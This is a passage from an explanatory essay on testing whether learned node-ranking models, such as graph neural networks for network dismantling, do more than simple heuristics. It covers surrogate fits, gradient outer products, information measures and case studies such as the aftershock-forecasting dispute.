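In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues built additive surrogates for neural networks trained on tabular data. They fitted a curve for each feature to the networks' scores, undoing the last step for classifiers as described above. To check the method, they trained a network on medical data after sorting some measurements, including respiration rate, into bins. The surrogate received only the original measurements, yet its curves had steps in the expected places. Any interactions in the network end up partly in the curves and partly in an unexplained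 remainder. As a compromise, one can add a few two-feature terms before moving on to boosted trees. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) describes this approach as both accurate and easy to interpret.

A gap between the additive surrogate and the boosted trees does not always mean that the ranking depends on an interaction. The formula "degree × (1 − clustering/2)" contains an interaction, but its logarithm is ln(degree) + ln(1 − clustering/2), a sum of two curves that ranks the nodes identically. If an increasing transformation of the scores, such as the logarithm, closes the gap, the ranking needs no interaction. No increasing transformation can close it when nodes that are low on both features and nodes that are high on both rank above nodes that are high on only one, because no sum of separate curves produces that order.

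Claim (c) can sometimes be settled without fitting anything. If two nodes have identical feature rows but different scores, the model must be using something outside the row. The size of these differences also limits how well any surrogate based on the row can reproduce the scores. On the eight-node network, for example, the untrained model that averages degree over each node and its neighbours gives the tied nodes E, F and G scores of 2.67, 2 and 1.67. Any function of degree, k-core number and clustering must give all three nodes the same prediction. The best such prediction is the mean of their scores, which limits R² to at most 0.87.

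Once GDM's fourth feature separates E, F and G, only the last step of the ladder can help. In that step, the analyst adds columns such as the average, sum and maximum of each feature over the node's neighbours, and over their neighbours if the model has more than one round of message passing. A higher R² on unseen networks supports (c), although the new columns might only be helping the surrogate approximate a difficult function of the node's own features. *Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) avoids choosing such columns by hand by using a simpler graph neural network as the surrogate. It also relates the surrogate's error in reproducing the original model to how faithful the resulting explanations are.

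What counts as (c) still depends on the list of features. *ARM-Explainer* (2025) explains the output of a graph neural network that looks for large groups of fully linked nodes. The network originally took three handcrafted features as input. The expanded list has ten, including the median and standard deviation of the neighbours' degrees. A surrogate that used these two features would be evidence of (c) for the original network, but only of (a) or (b) for the network with the expanded list.

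### Recovering the weights from gradients

The gradient of a model at an item lists, for each feature, how fast the score changes when that feature increases slightly. Neural-network software computes it automatically. If a score depends only on one weighted sum of the features, its gradient points in the same direction everywhere, and that direction gives the weights.

Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, turned this into a general method for engineering simulations with many inputs:

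1. Calculate the gradient g at each item, using standardised features so that the units do not matter.
2. Form the outer product ggᵀ, a square matrix that contains the product of every pair of entries in g.
3. Average these matrices over the items to get a matrix C.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C. The eigenvalue for each one is the average squared rate at which the score changes in that direction.

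Constantine and colleagues point out that this amounts to an uncentred principal component analysis of the gradients. The leading eigenvector of C is the direction in which the score changes most, unlike the first principal component of the features, which is the direction in which the items differ most.

Suppose the score is s = 1/(1 + e^−(2x₁ − x₂)), a sigmoid of 2x₁ − x₂. The sigmoid's slope is s(1 − s), so the gradient is s(1 − s) × (2, −1).

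| x₁, x₂ | Score s | s(1 − s) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.50, −0.25) |
| 0, 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | (0.39, −0.20) |
| 1, 0 | 0.88 | 0.10 | (0.21, −0.10) |

The gradients differ in length but all have the ratio 2 to −1. Each outer product is therefore a multiple of the matrix with rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1), and so is their average:

C = 0.037 × [4, −2; −2, 1].

This matrix has rank one, so only one of its two eigenvalues is nonzero (0.187). The leading eigenvector is (0.89, −0.45), which is (2, −1) scaled to length 1. One gradient would have been enough to find this direction. The first principal component of two standardised features could never give such unequal weights.

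The method also recovers the sum of degree and clustering, which the principal-component test missed. The model that adds these two features has gradient (1, 1) at every node, so the leading eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), which weights them equally.

If the second eigenvalue is clearly above zero, no single weighted sum of the features is enough to reproduce the model. For example, the score x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁), so if the features are independent and standardised, C has two eigenvalues of 1 and neither direction matters more than the other. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends keeping the directions whose eigenvalues come before the largest gap.

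A rank-one matrix does not prove that the ranking follows the weighted sum. The score (2x₁ − x₂)² also gives a rank-one matrix, with the same eigenvector as 2x₁ − x₂, but it ranks the items with the lowest and highest sums at the top. Plotting the score against the weighted sum shows whether it keeps rising, which is case (a), or rises and falls, which is case (b). The plot also shows which sign to use for the eigenvector, since its sign is arbitrary, like that of a principal component.

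In a graph neural network, a node's score has gradients with respect to its own features and its neighbours' features. Large gradients for the neighbours' features would support (c). The scores of boosted trees change in steps, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere, but an analyst can fit a smooth surrogate to the trees and use its gradients. Features that take only whole numbers also require some caution. GDM can compute a score for a degree of 3.2, but no node has that degree, so the gradient describes how the model behaves between the values that occur in practice.

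### What gradients have shown in practice

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, call C the average gradient outer product. They argue that training makes a network's layers amplify the directions that C picks out. For each layer, they compared C with the matrix WᵀW, where W is the layer's weights, and found a median correlation above 0.85 across 121 classification tasks. One network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 91% accuracy, but the matrix showed that it relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by about 4 points, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.

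The link between C and the weights is a conjecture, and it can fail. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) constructs training settings in which the predicted and actual weight matrices are nearly uncorrelated. It also derives a different formula that must hold once training with a penalty on large weights has converged. C can still be used to test a ranking, because that test depends only on how the score responds to the features, which C measures whether or not it resembles the network's weights.

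*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradients of a fitted model can reveal the right directions with far less data than the model needs to predict accurately. Suppose a score is a cubic function of one weighted sum of 100 inputs. Ignoring constant factors, accurate prediction would take about 100³ (a million) examples, but about 100^1.5 (1,000) could be enough to find the weights if the linear part of the score is strong enough. A smooth surrogate with a mediocre R² might therefore still give useful directions. But the proof assumes independent inputs that are each −1 or 1, which is very different from a table of correlated network features.

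The most complete application to handcrafted features comes from cosmology. Dark-matter halos are the dense clumps in which galaxies form. Wu, Muñoz and Eisenstein (2022), in *Non-parametric Lagrangian biasing from the insights of neural nets*, trained a network to predict where halos form from the density of matter in the early universe. They described each point by the density, its curvature and a measure of tidal forces. Calculating each of these after blurring the density map at three different levels gave nine features, which they reduced to seven before training.

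Wu and colleagues then computed the network's gradients at a million simulated particles. The first eigenvalue was three times the second and four times the third. They kept two directions because plots of the output showed that the second also mattered and the third mattered much less, although the largest gap between eigenvalues suggested keeping only one. They then trained a new network on only the two corresponding weighted sums of the features. With three levels of blurring, the new network matched the original in reproducing how halos cluster on large scales. With five closely spaced levels, whose features overlap heavily, the original predicted about 2% too little clustering, and the new network removed most of that error.

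The result shows that two weighted sums contain enough information for the task. It is weaker evidence about the original network, because Wu and colleagues trained the new network on the true halos and not on the original's output. Fitting it to the original's output as well would have tested directly whether two directions reproduce the original network. Their work also shows why the plot against the weighted sum matters. For all halos above a certain mass, the network's output rose steadily along the first direction, but for halos in a narrow mass range it rose and then fell, so sorting by the weighted sum would have given the wrong order.

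### The same scores can come from different mechanisms

A good fit shows that a formula can reproduce the model's ranking, but the model may compute that ranking in another way. If degree and k-core number rise together on every network tested, a formula that uses degree will closely reproduce a model that uses only the k-core number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, warns that a stand-in for a model can contain features that the model lacks and omit some of its mechanisms.

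In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how often models that agree on outputs also agree on reasons. They gave 11 language models the same yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time to see how much each affected the answer. For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their answers but only 0.45 between the effects of the removals. Much of the correlation between answers came from questions that both models answered correctly. For one pair, the squared correlation was 0.66 across all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split by their correct answer. None of these models had been fitted to imitate another, so a fitted surrogate might do better or worse.

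A combination of features that reproduces the model's ranking on many unseen networks is enough to answer whether the ranking contains anything that the features do not, but it only suggests candidates for the features the model relies on.

### Correlated features make the weights unstable

A surrogate's fit is usually much more reliable than its weights. Suppose a surrogate has a fitted weight for each of two standardised features whose correlation is 0.98. The variance of the estimated sum of the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + 0.98), and the variance of their estimated difference is proportional to 1/(1 − 0.98), which is 99 times as large. The data therefore determine the sum about ten times as precisely as the difference. On another sample, the weights might change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8 with almost no effect on the predictions.

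*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, 2026) shows that with many similar features the weights can also alternate between positive and negative for no meaningful reason. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reduces the problem, but Sharma still advises caution about interpreting the remaining pattern. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when they used several levels of blurring. The coefficients of the tidal measure jumped above and below zero, and they chose not to interpret them physically. Using the model's gradients doesn't avoid the problem. If two features always move together in the training data, the data provide little information about how the score should change when they move apart, so the model's gradient in that direction is partly arbitrary.

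*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports a similar problem in boosted trees, which choose among correlated features almost arbitrarily. A new random seed can therefore reverse the features' order of importance without changing accuracy much. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that, when features are correlated, no ranking of all of them by importance can be both true to the individual model and stable under retraining.

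Averaging the importances over many retrained models makes them stable but leaves some features tied. For a linear surrogate, *φ-Table* (2025) refits the weights on random resamples of the data and reports their stability next to the R². If degree and k-core number keep swapping ranks, it is better to report their combined contribution.

### A poor fit may be the surrogate's fault

A high R² on unseen data is strong evidence that the model's scores are a simple function of the features. A low R² is much weaker evidence that they aren't, because the surrogate may be unsuitable or badly fitted. For example, decision trees are usually built one split at a time. If a score is the product of two independent features that are each equally likely to be −1 or 1, splitting on either feature alone doesn't reduce the error, so the fitted trees may miss the interaction.

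The method of fitting can matter as much as the type of surrogate. Tan and colleagues compared their fitted curves with three other ways of summarising a network as a sum of separate effects. On loan-risk data, their best version reproduced the network's scores with a typical error of 1.71, compared with 3.85 to 5.93 for the others. Anyone who had tried only the alternatives would have overestimated how much of the network an additive formula could not reproduce.

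How closely a surrogate matches the model also depends on who builds it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model and an analyst each built surrogates of models that predict patients' outcomes. The language model's surrogates had an average error of 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's. For a patient with a predicted risk near 50%, those errors are about 3 and 5 percentage points.

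*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) recommends checking results with several families of surrogate. The analyst can also invent a formula that uses only the same features, calculate its scores on the same networks, and fit the surrogate to those scores. If the surrogate cannot recover this formula, its failure to reproduce the real model is not evidence for or against claim (c).

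### A good fit may not extend to unusual items

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines a surrogate's fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs. The choice of distribution can substantially change the measured fidelity. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² was about 0.65 in that range and in the richest tenth of areas, but 0.29 in the poorest tenth. Part of the drop could be because the network's predictions vary less among poorer areas, which lowers R² even if the errors stay the same size.

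Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a clearer failure. They trained small language models to match brackets, then reduced part of each model's internal calculations to four dimensions. The simplified version almost always made the same predictions as the original on sequences with familiar structures, but it often differed on new structures, where the original remained nearly perfect. Another simplification also differed from the original, but by doing slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

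In dismantling, the unusual nodes are often the hubs and bridges that should be removed first, so an analyst should also report the fit for the top 15% to 20% of nodes alone. A surrogate fitted on random networks also needs testing on real ones. *ARM-Explainer* found that the correlations between its node features differed considerably between two collections of graphs, so weights that work on one collection may fail on the other.

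Even a surrogate that closely matches the model everywhere may predict the actual outcome poorly. Eshbaugh trained another network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate that reproduced its predictions with an R² of 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78. The surrogate lost the non-linear part of the network, which gave the network its advantage, and presumably copied some of the network's errors.

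## Checking whether the simple ranking performs as well

A model's agreement with a heuristic ranking, whether measured by rank correlation or by fitting a surrogate, does not show which performs better. In the eight-node network, the degree order D, A, B, C, E, F, G, H has a dismantling AUC of 0.344. Moving only F, from sixth place to second, lowers the AUC to 0.250. Spearman's correlation between the two orders is 0.76, which happens to match the figure for GDM and its heuristic ranking. The order E, F, G, H, A, B, C, D removes the tail first and then the fully linked group. Its correlation with the degree order is −0.67, but its AUC is also 0.344.

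### Reading agreement and performance together

| | Model clearly better than the heuristic | Model about equal to the heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | A few changed positions matter | The heuristic can replace the model |
| Low agreement | The model has something this heuristic lacks | The model is different, with no sign of insight |

When agreement is high and the model is clearly better, the analyst can next find the items responsible by listing those that moved furthest, putting each one back where the heuristic had it, and measuring performance again. In the first example above, returning F to sixth place removes the whole gain, so F is the item to examine.

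Low agreement with a simple ranking and a clear gain over it do not establish claim (c), that the scores depend on something outside each item's own features, because another simple rule might perform just as well. For example, a model with an AUC of 0.234 on the eight nodes would beat static degree but only match adaptive degree. The comparison therefore needs to include every fixed rule on the analyst's list, which must be chosen before anyone sees the test results.

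Rankings often disagree but perform equally well when a task has many equally good solutions. Removing the tail first differs from the degree order about as much as a sensible order can, but it performs no better.

Tian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.762 between GDM and the heuristic ranking but no AUC for the heuristic ranking, so GDM may perform better than that ranking, equally well or worse. Removing the nodes of the same 1,000-node network in the heuristic order and measuring the AUC would show which, and it requires no training.

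### The aftershock network

A dispute in seismology depended on this comparison. A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and aftershocks follow. Seismologists often forecast where aftershocks will occur using the Coulomb failure stress change, which estimates whether the new stress pushes faults of a given orientation towards or away from slipping.

DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained a neural network to better predict where aftershocks occur. Mignan (2019) describes the set-up in *Forecasting aftershocks*. DeVries and colleagues divided the area around each of 199 large earthquakes into cells and labelled a cell 1 if it contained at least one aftershock and 0 otherwise. The network's 12 handcrafted input features were the absolute values of the six independent components of the stress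 change in a cell, and the negatives of those absolute values. The network had six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,451 adjustable parameters.

The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks scores higher than a randomly chosen cell without them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On earthquakes kept out of training, the network had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress.

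DeVries and colleagues also examined what the network had learned, and found that three simple measures of stress each explained more than 98% of the variance in its output. One of them is the sum of the absolute values of the six components, which is an equal-weight sum of half the network's inputs. But their abstract compared the network's performance with that of Coulomb stress, not with that of the simple measures.

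Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, made the missing comparison. They fitted a logistic regression, which is a neural network with a single unit:

probability of aftershocks = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ log₁₀ x)),

where x is one of the simple stress measures. With two fitted parameters, it had an AUC of 0.85. It also matched the network's precision of 5.4%, meaning that only 5.4% of the cells given a probability above one half actually contained an aftershock. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*.

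The logarithm and the logistic function are both increasing, so the regression ranks the cells exactly as x does, as long as b₁ is positive. Sorting the cells by the sum of their absolute stress components therefore gives the same AUC of 0.85 without fitting either parameter. Mignan and Broccardo point out that several members of the same team had already reported an AUC of about 0.85 for these measures in 2017.

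Their second model used no stress calculations. Its inputs were the distance r from the cell to the rupture and the earthquake's average slip d, both in metres:

b₀ + b₁ log₁₀ r + b₂ log₁₀ d, with b₀ = 10.18, b₁ = −2.32 and b₂ = 1.16.

The model reached 0.86. Because b₁ = −2b₂, it ranks cells by slip divided by the square of distance. Slip is the same for every cell around a given earthquake, so the model ranks those cells from nearest to farthest.

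Brendan Meade, a co-author of the original paper, replied in *Nature*. Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) quotes him as saying that the close match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper and one that we described in detail". He is right that the paper reported the agreement, since the 98% figure is in the abstract. His response does not address the point about performance. According to the abstract, machine learning improved the forecasts, but sorting on a measure the team had already studied would have given the same improvement over Coulomb stress.

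Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, separately argued in *Stand Up for Best Practices* that test data had leaked into training and made the network's accuracy unrealistically high. DeVries and Meade rejected this. A ranking by stress involves no fitting, so leakage cannot inflate its accuracy. This is another reason to include such a ranking in any comparison.

Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2021) later tested how well each method estimated the number of aftershocks, not just the yes-or-no labels, in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?* The simple stress measures did better than both classic Coulomb stress and the distance–slip model. "Nearest first" is therefore a strong baseline, but it probably doesn't capture everything the simple stress measures do.

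The low score for Coulomb stress may also come partly from the scoring method. Coulomb stress is negative in some areas close to the rupture, so those areas rank below distant cells where stress barely changed. A few aftershocks in the negative areas can lower the AUC a lot. *On the Use of Statistical Tests for Evaluating Spatial Earthquake Forecasts* describes an artificial test in which every earthquake fell where Coulomb stress was positive. Even this "perfect" Coulomb forecast barely beat one based only on distance. Mignan suspects that a different assumption about how much regional stress the main earthquake releases would raise the AUC for Coulomb stress to about 0.85 as well, but calls this speculation. Either way, 0.583 was a weak baseline, and beating it by a wide margin was little evidence that a deep network was needed.

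A learned model can still be useful when it is only as accurate as a simpler method. GlobalSpec's *AI tool forecasts earthquake aftershock risk in just seconds* describes a later model, built for a different forecasting task, that performed much like the standard statistical method but returned results in seconds instead of hours. In the 2018 case, however, the simple ranking also needed less computation than the learned model.

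### How much information the heuristic leaves over

Agreement and performance can also go into one formula. Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of how much of a model's performance a simpler predictor explains:

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

Here Y is the truth, F is the model's output and L is the simple predictor's output. The first term measures, in bits, how much knowing F reduces uncertainty about Y. The second term measures how much F still reduces that uncertainty once L is known. Their difference, μ, is the part of the model's performance that L accounts for.

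Suppose aftershocks occur in cells 1 to 4 of a group of eight. A simple rule flags cells 1, 2, 3 and 5, so it classifies six of the eight correctly. A model flags the same cells plus cell 4, so it classifies seven correctly.

1. Half the cells have aftershocks, so the initial uncertainty about a cell is 1 bit. Four of the five cells the model flags have aftershocks, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each of them. None of the other three does, which leaves no uncertainty. The average is 5/8 × 0.72, or 0.45, so I(F; Y) is 0.55.
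2. The model flags all four cells that the rule flags, so it adds nothing there. One of the four cells that the rule leaves out has aftershocks, an uncertainty of 0.81 bits, and the model removes all of it by flagging cell 4. Averaged over both halves, I(F; Y | L) is 0.41.
3. The difference is 0.14.

The model and the rule agree on seven of the eight cells, but the rule accounts for only about a quarter of the model's information. This result falls under high agreement and clear gain in the table, and cell 4 corresponds to node F.

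The next table adds a copy of the rule and a third model, which flags cells 1, 2, 4 and 6.

| Model | Correct | Agreement with the rule | I(F; Y) | I(F; Y given L) | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the rule | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Rule plus cell 4 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Different errors | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.19 | 0.31 | −0.12 |

In the last row, the model is as accurate as the rule, but μ is negative because the model adds more information when the rule is already known than it provides alone. The two are always right when they agree, and each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. Together they provide 0.50 bits, compared with 0.19 for either alone. A model with low agreement and no gain may therefore still be useful in combination with the heuristic. Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee a benefit, so the combination needs to be tested.

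Small samples inflate the estimate of the leftover information. If F adds nothing to L, and all three variables are yes-or-no, the estimate still averages roughly 1.44 bits divided by the number of items, which is about 0.0014 bits for 1,000 items but 0.18 for eight. The numbers above therefore make sense only if the eight cells are the whole population.

The cut-offs also matter. If F and L come from the same ranking, but F flags the top 10% and L the top 20%, F adds information to L even though the model has learned nothing new. Using the same cut-off for both, or dividing L into many narrow bands, prevents this.

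### Learned and unlearned methods in network dismantling

The performance figures for dismantling depend heavily on who ran the comparison. Tian and colleagues report each method's AUC on 48 real networks, scaled so that MIND's AUC on each network is 100. The averages are 104 for GDM, 108 for Explosive Immunization, 115 for FINDER (an earlier reinforcement-learning model) and 120 for adaptive degree. Explosive Immunization involves no learning. It adds nodes to an empty network in an order that delays the appearance of a large component, then reverses that order.

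MIND beat the adaptive degree rule on all 48 networks. GDM beat the rule on 39, lost on eight and tied on one, even though GDM ranks the nodes only once.

A few networks account for much of the average gap. Adaptive degree scored 210 on a network of Stanford web pages and 193 and 185 on two road networks. Its median over the 48 networks is 112, compared with 105 for GDM.

MIND's lead over Explosive Immunization is less secure. On the San Francisco road network, Explosive Immunization scored 15.5 to MIND's 100, so its AUC was less than a sixth of MIND's. If Explosive Immunization were the reference, MIND would score 645 on that network. An arithmetic average of ratios therefore depends on which method is set to 100. The geometric mean does not depend on that choice, and it puts Explosive Immunization at 99.9, level with MIND. MIND usually did better, but it sometimes lost by a wide margin.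 Tian and colleagues attribute MIND's weakness on technological networks to the networks' length, because some are over 100 links across and message passing has limited reach.

Yang and colleagues make the broader comparison, across their 185 networks. The second column below shows the share of nodes a method has to remove before the largest component shrinks to a tenth of the network.

| Method | Median share removed | Median AUC | Networks completed |
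|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 77.3% | 0.397 | 100% |
| Static degree | 20.0% | 0.108 | 100% |
| Adaptive degree | 16.1% | 0.089 | 100% |
| GDM | 16.1% | 0.095 | 91.9% |
| FINDER | 15.3% | 0.092 | 100% |
| MIND | 14.7% | 0.086 | 85.4% |
| GDM with reinsertion | 12.2% | 0.082 | 90.3% |
| Explosive Immunization | 11.9% | 0.065 | 99.5% |
| CoreHD | 10.7% | 0.082 | 100% |
| Adaptive betweenness | 10.3% | 0.054 | 67.0% |

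Ranking nodes once by degree achieves most of the possible improvement over a random order. The learned models improve on this static ranking by about as much as recounting each node's links during removal does. CoreHD, which is also based on degree, removes a considerably smaller share of nodes than any of the learned models. It removes the best-connected nodes of the 2-core, then breaks up the remaining branches and puts back any nodes it did not need to remove.

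That last step, called reinsertion, involves no learning, but adding it to GDM lowers the median share removed from 16.1% to 12.2%. This improvement is as large as the gain from replacing static degree with adaptive degree. Comparing a learned model without reinsertion to a heuristic with it therefore mixes the effect of the ranking with the effect of reinsertion. Running both methods with and without reinsertion would separate these effects.

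Leaving failed runs out of the medians can favour methods that fail on difficult cases. Adaptive betweenness, which repeatedly removes the node on the most shortest paths, has the best figures in the table, but it did not finish on any network with more than 100,000 nodes. Yang and colleagues therefore also rank the methods on each network, put failed runs last, and average the ranks. By AUC, Explosive Immunization comes first with an average rank of 3.4, and MIND, the best of the learned models, comes fourth with 9.7. This has the opposite bias, since running out of memory counts as the worst possible result.

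The two studies' results for GDM differ. It beat adaptive degree on most of Tian and colleagues' networks, but its median AUC is slightly worse than adaptive degree's in the larger benchmark. This may be partly because adaptive degree's median includes about 15 networks that GDM did not complete. The removal rule may also matter. Grassia and colleagues skip any node that no longer belongs to the largest component, whereas Yang and colleagues remove nodes in descending order of score. If they did not keep the skipping rule, GDM's sequence may be less efficient. Comparing the two methods network by network, on the roughly 170 networks that both completed and with the same removal rule, would test both explanations.

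### The dispute over greedy algorithms

Researchers have had the same argument about other graph problems. The best-studied case is the maximum independent set problem, where the goal is to find the largest set of nodes with no links between them. A greedy algorithm, such as adaptive degree, takes the option that looks best at each step and never reconsiders. For maximum independent set, the greedy algorithm picks the node with the fewest links, deletes it and its neighbours, recounts the links, and repeats.

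Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2022) reported that their graph neural network for this problem matched or outperformed existing solvers. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) compared the network's published results with those of the greedy rule. On random graphs where every node has five links, the greedy rule's sets were 6% larger. With a million nodes, the greedy rule was more than 10,000 times faster. They proposed the greedy rule as a minimal benchmark that any new method must beat to be taken seriously.

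Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied that greedy rules are expected to do well on sparse graphs, so these graphs are not representative. They pointed to their graph colouring results, where they say such networks can outperform greedy algorithms, especially on dense graphs.

*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025), a later and larger comparison, tested four learned solvers, though not the one in the original dispute. The best conventional solver's lead over them grew as graphs became larger or denser. The study is especially useful because it also measured agreement with the greedy rule, by checking at each step whether a solver chose a node with the fewest remaining links. The set sizes below are averages for random graphs with 1,000 nodes and 100 links per node, and the middle column gives the general pattern on random graphs.

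| Solver | Steps that match the greedy rule | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | All | 60.6 |
| LTFT (learned) | Over 85% on most of the denser graphs | 60.9 |
| DIFUSCO (learned) | Few throughout | 55.4 |
| LwD (learned) | Few in the first third, many later | 63.9 |
| ReduMIS (not learned) | Few in the first third, many later | 66.6 |

LTFT usually makes the same choices as the greedy rule and performs equally well, so the rule can replace it. On the graphs where LTFT departed from the rule more often, it did worse than the rule, which suggests that its departures were mostly mistakes. DIFUSCO differs from the rule and performs worse. LwD and ReduMIS perform better than the rule, and their gain seems to come from their early choices, since their later choices mostly match the rule's. An overall agreement score would have hidden this difference between early and later choices.

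DIFUSCO, LwD and ReduMIS do not build their sets one node at a time, so Wu, Zhao and Arora had to reconstruct an order from each finished set to measure agreement. They repeatedly took the remaining member with the fewest links, broke ties at random, and kept the most greedy-looking of 100 attempts. This makes a solver look as greedy as possible, so the low agreement in the first third is convincing, but the high agreement later is weaker evidence about how the solver reached its answer.

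A neural network that looks competitive on small problems may do worse than conventional methods on larger ones. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested a version of Schuetz and colleagues' type of network on graph colouring, where linked nodes must have different colours. On graphs of up to 256 nodes, the sizes used in training, the network looked competitive with three colours, solving 92% of the solvable problems against 90% for simulated annealing, a standard search method. With five colours it solved 69%, against 75% for simulated annealing and 81% for the best conventional method. Skenderi and colleagues then estimated how many links per node each method could handle on very large graphs with five colours. The limit was at most 11.4 for the neural network and 13.0 for the best conventional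 method, while solutions exist up to about 13.7.

Min and Gomes (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, object to judging a model simply by whether it beats a greedy rule. They take the comparison "as a diagnostic rather than as a verdict". Greedy rules do best where good local choices add up to a good overall solution, so losing to one in those cases is weak evidence about what a model can represent. Min and Gomes argue that a model has to beat a greedy rule where local choices are not enough, and that a lasting gain in those cases is evidence that the model has learned about the structure of the whole problem.

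They test this on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The greedy rule is to go to the nearest unvisited city. Their graph neural network produces a complete tour in one pass, without search. For 100 cities, its tours were on average 5.6% longer than the shortest possible, compared with 24.8% for the greedy rule. For 500 cities, the figures were 13.3% and 26.1%.

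The network has clearly learned something that "go to the nearest city" lacks, but this doesn't show that it has learned more than simple rules in general. At 500 cities, its tours are the same average length as those from a construction method Nicos Christofides published in 1976, and slightly longer than those from 2-opt, which repeatedly reconnects pairs of links to shorten a tour. The network's advantage over these stronger baselines at this size is speed, since it took about six milliseconds per problem on a graphics processor, while they took seconds on an ordinary processor.

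## Changing the inputs to see what the model uses

Features such as degree and k-core number tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them a model's scores depend on just by observing its scores on existing networks. An analyst can test this by changing one input while keeping the rest fixed. If the score changes, it depends on that input.

### Two nodes with the same features

A decisive test of claim (c), that a node's score depends on something outside its own features, is to find or build two nodes with identical features but different surroundings and compare their scores. If the scores reliably differ, a node's score is not a function of its own features alone.

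On the eight-node network, E, F and G have the same values for three of GDM's features, but their chi-square statistics differ. Adding a ninth node, I, to the end of the tail makes F and G match on all of GDM's features. Both now have degree 2, k-core number 1 and clustering 0, and their chi-square statistics are 0 because all their neighbours have degree 2.

Removing G is more useful than removing F. Suppose the goal is to leave no connected component larger than two nodes. Three removals can achieve this only if they are D, G and one of A, B and C. Removing G splits the five-node tail into two pairs, while removing F leaves G, H and I joined. The method that produced GDM's training labels would therefore label G as 1 and F as 0, but a model that used only each node's own features would have to score them equally.

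A graph neural network can distinguish F from G because their neighbours E and H have different features, but an untrained network can too. Averaging degree over each node and its neighbours twice gives F a score of 2.22 and G a score of 1.89. This calculation passes the test without any learning, and it ranks F, the less useful node, first.

The test therefore also needs to check whether the higher score goes to the right node. Over many matched pairs, the analyst counts how often the node that good solutions remove gets the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and an untrained copy of the model gives a more demanding baseline. It is best to use several good solutions, because *Network dismantling* (2016) found that other nodes can replace any low-degree node in a good removal set without making the set much larger.

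Exact matches are common among nodes with few links and rare among hubs. To test a hub, the analyst can change the network further away from it, recompute the hub's features to confirm they haven't changed, and score it again. Adding node I, for example, left F's four features unchanged, so any change in F's score must come from its surroundings.

Dropout and rounding can change a node's score even when the inputs stay the same. Grassia and colleagues trained GDM with dropout, which sets a randomly chosen 30% of the values inside the model to zero. If dropout stays on during the test, a node gets a new score each time. Rounding can also change the last decimals when the software adds up the neighbours' values in a different order. Scoring the same network several times, with the nodes renumbered, shows how large these differences are.

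The test can also miss a real dependence if the surroundings differ only outside the range of the model's message passing. GDM has at most four rounds of message passing, so its range is at most four links. On a path of 101 nodes, nodes 7 to 95 have identical features and identical surroundings within four links, so GDM must give them all the same score. Yet removing node 51 cuts the path in half, while removing node 7 cuts off only six nodes.

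### GDM's toy networks and single-feature models

The first of Grassia and colleagues' two toy networks has three star-shaped groups joined by a bridge node. Removing nodes in order of betweenness takes out the bridge and then the three centres. GDM removed only the centres, reaching the same component size with three removals instead of four. So GDM does not simply follow betweenness, although on this network it could still be following degree.

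On the second network, the fully linked group with a tail, GDM beat both the betweenness order and the degree order, but a weighted sum of two features could explain that. The same kind of network could still settle claim (c), because the inner nodes of a long enough tail have identical values for all four features, as F and G do above. Grassia and colleagues show the order in which GDM removed the nodes, but not whether any nodes had equal scores. The scores of the inner nodes would show whether GDM scored them differently.

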